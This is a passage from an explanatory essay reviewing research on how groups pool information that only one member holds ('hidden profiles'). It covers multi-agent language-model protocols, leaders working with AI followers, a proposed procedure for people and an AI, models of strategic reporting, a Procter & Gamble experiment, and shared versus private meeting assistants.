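The guarantee covers one step at a time and concerns a score that doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't mean the group has a 90% chance of being right. If all the agents become surer of a wrong answer, uncertainty and disagreement both fall, and the score improves. The penalty for premature consensus only partly offsets this, and it disappears after the first few rounds.

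Babu and colleagues still got impressive results when they tested twelve models on HiddenBench and on a set of travel-planning problems they generated.

| Procedure | HiddenBench | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents speak in a fixed order | 26% | 50% |
| Agents have every fact but don't discuss | 70% | 37% |
| Consilience with fixed rules | 83% | 65% |
| Consilience with a language model as controller, able to call a vote | 80% | 67% |

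On HiddenBench, the best version of Consilience matched or beat the full-information score for all of the twelve models except the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. A group can outperform agents that have every fact because models may overlook evidence when they get it all at once, and the fully informed agents had no discussion to help them notice what they had missed.

The HiddenBench scores may not be directly comparable. Consilience's scores are all multiples of 1/45, while the comparison scores fit three runs of all 65 tasks, so they seem to come from different sets of tasks or runs. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 57 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that the fixed-order discussion included no specific requests for facts. Li and colleagues' protocol, which also follows a fixed schedule but includes such requests, scored between 73% and 80% on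 a smaller set of tasks with other models. Some of Consilience's advantage may therefore come from asking for new facts at all, rather than from asking at the right moment.

In Babu and colleagues' tests, fixed rules did at least as well on HiddenBench as more sophisticated controllers, and choosing at random among the acceptable interventions still worked well. Removing the Route intervention did the most harm, followed by removing Seek evidence, while removing Clarify made little difference and sometimes helped. Getting facts from quiet agents therefore mattered more than arguing. Similarly, Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator drew out more facts by calling on quiet people.

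A committee could borrow the interventions and the rules for choosing a speaker, but the checking step would be hard to use with people. In that step, the software runs four versions of an agent's next message and keeps one, but a person can't reply four times from the same state of mind.

### The skill of the person asking

Users of a commercial assistant usually can't change how it takes part in a discussion, but they can change what they ask it. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming measured how much this varies between people. They had 249 leaders solve six puzzles with human followers and six with followers played by GPT-4o.

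In a typical puzzle, the group had to work out what species a strange fish belonged to and which virus it had, with five possible answers to each question. The leader and three followers each had eight clues, four that everyone had and four that no one else had. The leader therefore had to get twelve of the twenty clues from the followers. Some clues ruled out an answer, and others were irrelevant. The followers could talk only to the leader, who then divided 100 points among the answers according to how likely each seemed.

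Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10% and often gave answers not much better than a uniform guess. Most of the difference between leaders remained after adjusting for typing speed, reasoning ability and skill at solving such puzzles alone. Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI agents (correlation 0.81 after correction for measurement error).

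Good leaders asked more questions and their conversations went back and forth more, but the number of words made no reliable difference. This fits what went wrong in Bean and colleagues' medical conversations, where people often left out symptoms or asked narrow questions. But the number of questions accounts for only about 2% of the variation between leaders, so telling people to ask more would probably not turn a bad leader into a good one. What people ask, and what they do with the answers, may matter more than how often they ask. Weidmann and colleagues describe their findings about communication as exploratory.

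Unlike in a strict hidden profile, the shared clues in the puzzles did not lead everyone towards the same wrong answer, so leaders had no favoured answer to overcome and good reason to keep asking.

The National Communication Association's *Why Can't Groups Focus on New Information?* (2009) reports that dividing a group into one decision-maker and a set of advisors may increase its focus on unique information. The decision-maker has an obvious reason to ask questions, and the advisors are there to tell that person something new.

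### A procedure for three people and an AI

Several of these ideas can be combined into one procedure. For example, suppose an AI has some of the facts about candidates A and B. As before, everyone knows A's three faults and B's three assets. But each of the three people now has only one of A's assets and one of B's faults, and the AI has the other three of each.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Who is ahead |
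|---|---|---|---|
| One person's facts | 1 asset, 3 faults | 3 assets, 1 fault | B |
| The three people's facts, pooled | 3 assets, 3 faults | 3 assets, 3 faults | Tie |
| The AI's facts | 3 assets, 3 faults | 3 assets, 3 faults | Tie |
| All facts pooled | 6 assets, 3 faults | 3 assets, 6 faults | A |

Neither the people nor the AI can settle the question alone. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Announce the difference.** The chair tells everyone that their files differ and that the AI has read documents nobody else has seen.
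2. **List facts separately.** Before anyone names a favourite, each person writes down every fact in their file, including those that seem unimportant. The AI does the same. If nobody forgets anything, the people list eight facts each and the AI lists twelve, which makes 36 entries.
3. **Merge the lists.** The AI removes the repetitions, leaving eighteen facts. A's faults now appear once each instead of four times. Everyone checks that their own facts have survived.
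4. **Mark the facts that only one party held.** There are twelve of these, six from the people and six from the AI. Each comes with the document it is from, so that the others can check it.
5. **Ask for what is missing.** The AI asks whoever has contributed least whether there is anything to add.
6. **Give preferences last.** Everyone writes down a choice and a reason, then all reveal them together and discuss any disagreement. The AI gives its own recommendation after the people, if at all.

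The procedure can work even if people forget many of their facts. The AI's list alone produces a tie, so one more fact from any of the three people puts A ahead. If each of the six unshared facts they hold between them had only a 30% chance of coming up, the chance of at least one coming up would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. But if the AI left out its own facts, the people could list all of theirs and still only reach a tie.

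None of the experiments above tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for its steps is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Announce the difference | Moderate for discussion in human groups; no direct test with facts that only an AI holds |
| List facts before naming a favourite | Strong for individuals who see all the facts before choosing; indirect for groups |
| Merge the lists and add the AI's facts | Good for an AI that already has every fact; none for merging lists that people write |
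| Mark the facts that only one party held | None |
| Ask for what is missing | Good for groups of models; in human groups, an AI facilitator drew out more facts but did not improve decisions |
| Give preferences last | Good evidence that early preferences do harm; none for this exact order in a group with an AI |

Marking is meant to show people which facts are new to them, but it also shows them that nobody else can vouch for those facts, which makes it the step most likely to backfire. Linking to the original document might solve this, as might labelling the facts "new to the group" instead of "one source only". An experiment could give groups the same merged list with no marks, with marks, or with marks and documents, and compare how often the groups in each condition choose A.

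## Do the laboratory results apply to assistants at work?

The procedure for three people and an AI works only if everyone is willing to write down all they know. Participants in hidden-profile experiments usually are, because they are strangers who share a goal and gain nothing by withholding facts. The researchers also know which option is best and have divided the facts neatly among the participants. Few offices have these conditions. Some of the differences may make real groups decide better than groups in the experiments, and others may make them decide worse.

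### What the tasks leave out

A researcher can call a group's choice wrong only because someone decided beforehand which option was best. In the pilot and city tasks, for example, a group that passed over the option with the most merits may have cared about other things. That is a fair objection to scoring decisions as correct, but it doesn't affect counts of which facts came up. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that teams that shared more information performed better in every type of study they compared, though these are correlations.

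Researchers also arrange the facts so that the shared ones mislead, a setup called a hidden profile, which may seldom arise by chance. In Zercher and colleagues' experiment, a fully informed AI raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. If one in twenty of a company's decisions is a hidden profile, the same AI would raise the company's overall success rate by two points. It would cancel that benefit if it made the other nineteen decisions about two points worse, for example by prolonging easy discussions or raising doubts about good choices. Zercher and colleagues couldn't have detected such a loss, because all their teams had a hidden profile. But a committee can't tell which of its decisions are hidden profiles, and getting one wrong may be expensive.

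Information at work is messier than the facts printed on cards in an experiment. Two people may half remember the same report, while a third knows only that it exists. People can look things up, which makes the task easier, but nobody tells them how many facts are missing. An assistant with a good search tool should help with whatever is in writing, but it can't find what a former employer said over the phone about a candidate.

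Sohrab, Waller and Kaplan (2015) reviewed three decades of this research and concluded that variations on Stasser and Titus's original design had reached maturity. They called for new settings closer to the complex, changing ways teams handle information. Research on AI has often gone back to the old design instead, with good reason. Unless researchers hand out the facts themselves, they rarely know which facts only one person held, so they can't tell whether an AI brought them out.

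### Members with reasons to keep quiet

Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) questioned the assumption that group members cooperate. They argued that members of real groups have both cooperative and competitive motives, and that these affect which facts they share and how they use the facts they hear. Suppose a department head on a hiring panel wants B because B would take over an unpopular course. If only the department head knows that B left a previous job after a dispute, they may keep it from the panel. Under the sampling model, this would be classed as forgetting, but a better memory wouldn't help because the department head is withholding the fact deliberately.

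This criticism suggests that the human part of the problem is worse at work than in the laboratory, and it affects each possible role of an AI differently. An AI facilitator can ask the department head whether there is anything to add, but the department head will say no. A fully informed AI could mention the dispute if it appears in a reference letter, but somebody has to give the AI that letter, and that person might be the department head. People with a favourite can also dismiss an awkward fact from an AI by saying that it probably made the fact up.

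### When early disclosure changes what people report

Conflicting interests may also change the best time for an AI to speak. Gurkan and Yan's results favoured sharing facts early, but their participants were all trying to produce the same ranking. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of workers who disagree with each other and with their firm. It includes numerical examples but no human participants.

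In the model, two regional managers each have to raise or lower activity. Each knows which direction suits local conditions, and each privately favours a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. An AI knows the forecast, which determines how large the adjustment should be. The AI first tells both managers something about the forecast. Each manager then sends the AI a report that nobody can check, and the AI passes both on unchanged. Each manager then chooses an adjustment, trying to stay close both to their own target and to what the other manager does.

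Suppose headquarters wants an adjustment of size m, and private preferences shift a manager's target by 1, so an eager manager wants m + 1 and a cautious one wants m − 1. If each manager gives a fifth of the weight to matching the other, the other manager moves, on average, by a sixth of the target the report suggests. The cautious manager wants that movement to be as close as possible to their own target.

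| Size headquarters wants (m) | Cautious manager's target | Colleague's average move after an honest report | Colleague's average move if the cautious manager claims to be eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

A cautious manager can bring the colleague closer to their own target by being honest when the forecast is 1.1 and by exaggerating when it is 1.3, with the tipping point at 1.2. So if the AI announces a forecast of 1.3, the firm can't rely on each manager to report honestly how strongly they want to respond. In one of Sinchaisri and Wang's examples, the firm does best if the AI says only that the figure lies between about 1.10 and 1.30. The managers then plan for 1.2, at which cautious managers have just enough reason to be honest. If coordination gets more than about 41% of the weight, however, the firm prefers that the AI disclose the whole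 forecast and that the managers not share their preferences.

Hidden profiles depend on facts, and in this version of the model the managers report their local conditions honestly whatever the AI discloses. They have a reason to misreport only if one of them might want to move in the opposite direction from headquarters. Suppose m could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the AI discloses only whether it is above or below 1, so the managers expect either 1.5 or 0.5. When they expect 0.5, a cautious manager has a target of −0.5 and would rather mislead the colleague about local conditions.

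If the AI waits until the managers have reported, the cautious manager must report without knowing which figure is coming. When eager and cautious managers are equally common, the gain from honesty is proportional to m × (m − 1), where m is now the expected size. This product is −0.25 for the low figure and +0.75 for the high one. The average is positive, so the manager reports honestly.

This is a reason to collect people's facts before showing them the AI's, at least when their interests conflict. The procedure for three people and an AI already does this, as long as nobody sees the AI's list before finishing their own.

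I would not conclude much more than that from the model. It assumes that the managers reason perfectly about each other's incentives, know the AI's disclosure policy, and settle on whichever pattern of reporting is best for the firm. At work, an AI with access to the files could also check some of the reports. The benefit of selective disclosure is also often tiny. In an example where the managers agree with headquarters about direction, disclosing the whole forecast reduces the firm's losses by about 3.3%, and the best selective disclosure adds about 0.07%. The gain is 4.9% in an example where managers may want opposite directions and coordination matters a great deal.

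### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested AI in conditions much closer to ordinary work. Between May and July 2024, they ran one-day online workshops in which Procter & Gamble employees developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. They analysed 791 people, 776 of whom provided complete data. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI was GPT-4, or GPT-4o in July, and the people using it received an hour's training.

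Experts who didn't know how each solution had been produced scored its quality from 1 to 10.

| | Solutions | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Giving pairs AI raised quality by only 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top solutions, but their lead was statistically clear only over people working alone without AI.

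The AI also reduced the difference between the two professions. Without it, researchers working alone proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff more market-oriented ones, but the two groups' solutions were about equally technical when they used it. Pairs without AI tended to produce solutions that were either clearly technical or clearly commercial, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the more influential partner's view probably prevailed. Pairs with AI produced fewer one-sided solutions.

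That could mean GPT-4 helped the less influential partner's knowledge get into the solution. It could equally mean GPT-4 supplied a generic version of the missing perspective, so the pair needed less from that partner. The results for less experienced staff fit the second explanation a little better. Among people who seldom worked on new products, having a partner improved quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, while AI improved the work of those working alone by 0.32. The estimates for this group are imprecise, but they suggest that general expertise accounted for much of the benefit.

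The experiment can't settle this, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not record what only one partner knew beforehand or whether it came up. They measured the quality, novelty, feasibility and technicality of the solutions, along with people's emotions and confidence. But they transcribed the pairs' conversations, so someone could search the transcripts for facts that only a chemist or only a marketer was likely to know.

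The results on choosing among ideas are less encouraging for committees. Everyone produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's approval may have made people less critical, or that people may have understood ideas less well when an AI had helped to write them. They also note that people may not have used the AI for this step. At Procter & Gamble, better ideas more than made up for worse selection. A hiring committee has to choose from the candidates who applied, so it can't make up for worse selection by generating better options.

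### One assistant each, or one for the meeting

Developers now offer assistants both for individual members and for whole meetings. Zoom's connector lets people search their meeting summaries and transcripts in Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026) describes a version of Claude that joins a video call as a visible participant, takes notes and answers questions. According to *Itt a meetingek eminens résztvevője, a Claude Meetings* (2026), from the Hungarian technology site HWSW, it does largely what Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini already do in meetings, but also starts on the resulting work during the call. In May, Google moved the Ask Gemini prompt box in its video calls to make it easier to reach (Google, 2026).

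A shared assistant is better placed to bring facts to the whole group. Everyone on the call can see what Claude posts in the chat. If a private assistant tells one member the same fact, the others hear it only if that member passes it on. If the chance of that is 30%, as in the judges' example, the group would miss the fact 70% of the time. Everyone can also see what people have asked a shared assistant, and may notice that all the questions are about B's strengths.

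But somebody still has to know what to ask. In Anthropic's example, a team is planning a customer event and a member asks what last year's event cost. Claude asks that member for permission to look it up, posts the figure and compares it with the current plan. This gives the whole team a fact that was in one person's files, which is what solving a hidden profile requires.

The permission rule also lets people withhold information strategically. Claude uses each person's connected tools only if that person agrees, so the department head could decline to let it search the reference letters. The rule is probably right for privacy, but it means that an assistant connected to everyone's files isn't necessarily a fully informed AI.

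With a private assistant, a junior member can ask a basic question or try out an objection to the boss's preferred option without an audience. Claude Meetings saves a transcript that colleagues on the invitation can read, which might make people more careful about what they say. People who consult an AI alone, however, may leave out facts it needs, as Bean and colleagues' participants did with their symptoms. Córdova and colleagues found equal success rates with private and public messages, but their AI had no facts about the candidates to pass on, so the result is of little help in choosing between private and shared assistants.

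### When everyone asks the same model

Private assistants could create a problem that members would find hard to notice during a meeting. If they all consult the same model beforehand, whatever it tells them becomes shared information, while the facts that only one member knows stay unshared.

Suppose three people are choosing between A and B and start at even odds. Each knows one independent fact that the others don't, and each fact adds 0.5 to the log-odds that A is better. Before they meet, each privately asks the same model for advice and gets the same sound argument for B, which lowers those log-odds by 1.

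| | Each member's view of A | All the evidence pooled, with each item counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking the model | +0.5 (62%) | +1.5 (82%) |
| After asking the model | −0.5 (38%) | +0.5 (62%) |

The argument should make the group less confident in A without changing its choice, but every member now prefers B. A quick vote would have chosen A, the right answer, before the private conversations turned the decision into a hidden profile.

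Discussion may not repair the damage. If each member again has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they hold, at least one of the three raises the model's argument 66% of the time. A member needs to hear both of the other members' facts to prefer A again, and that happens only 9% of the time. The model's argument also benefits from social validation, since all three members can confirm it. Unless they say where they got it, they may mistake their agreement for three independent judgements.

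A shared assistant wouldn't remove the problem, because all three members would still have heard the argument for B. They would at least know that it was one argument from one source. They could also share their own facts with each other before asking the assistant.

No experiment discussed so far tests this argument directly. The self-reflection trial by Li, Qian and colleagues came close, because members talked privately to the same chatbot before meeting, but the chatbot was meant to question their reasoning, not to supply facts about the options.

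The Procter & Gamble experiment offers some indirect support. People from different professions produced more similar kinds of solution when they worked separately with the same AI, and many submitted solutions in which the AI had written more than three quarters of the sentences. If they had met to choose a solution, they might have brought much the same material. This is only suggestive, because two equally technical solutions can have nothing else in common. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave everyone with AI the same recommended prompts, though only 38% used them.

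The argument is weaker when people get different answers, for example because they ask different questions or their assistants search different files. The AI could then remind each person of facts that the others lack. The argument applies best to a model's general knowledge and to documents that everyone's assistant can read.

*AI can make everyone work faster. What happens to the team?* (Brouwers, 2026) reports a talk in which Josette Gevers, a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, imagined two software developers who each ask an AI for help instead of asking each other. Both get sensible answers, but their work turns out to be incompatible. Gevers recommends that teams write the prompt together, with everyone saying what context matters. This is advice and not an experimental result, but it would make people state some of their own facts before the AI gives them a common starting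 point.

An experiment could test the whole argument with a task in which members' own facts favour the right option until they hear from the model. In some groups, members would consult the model privately. In others, they would consult it together, either immediately or after listing their own facts. Researchers would count how often members mention the model's points and their own, and ask them how many independent sources they think each point has. If the argument is right, the groups whose members consulted the model privately should repeat its points most and overestimate the number of sources behind them.
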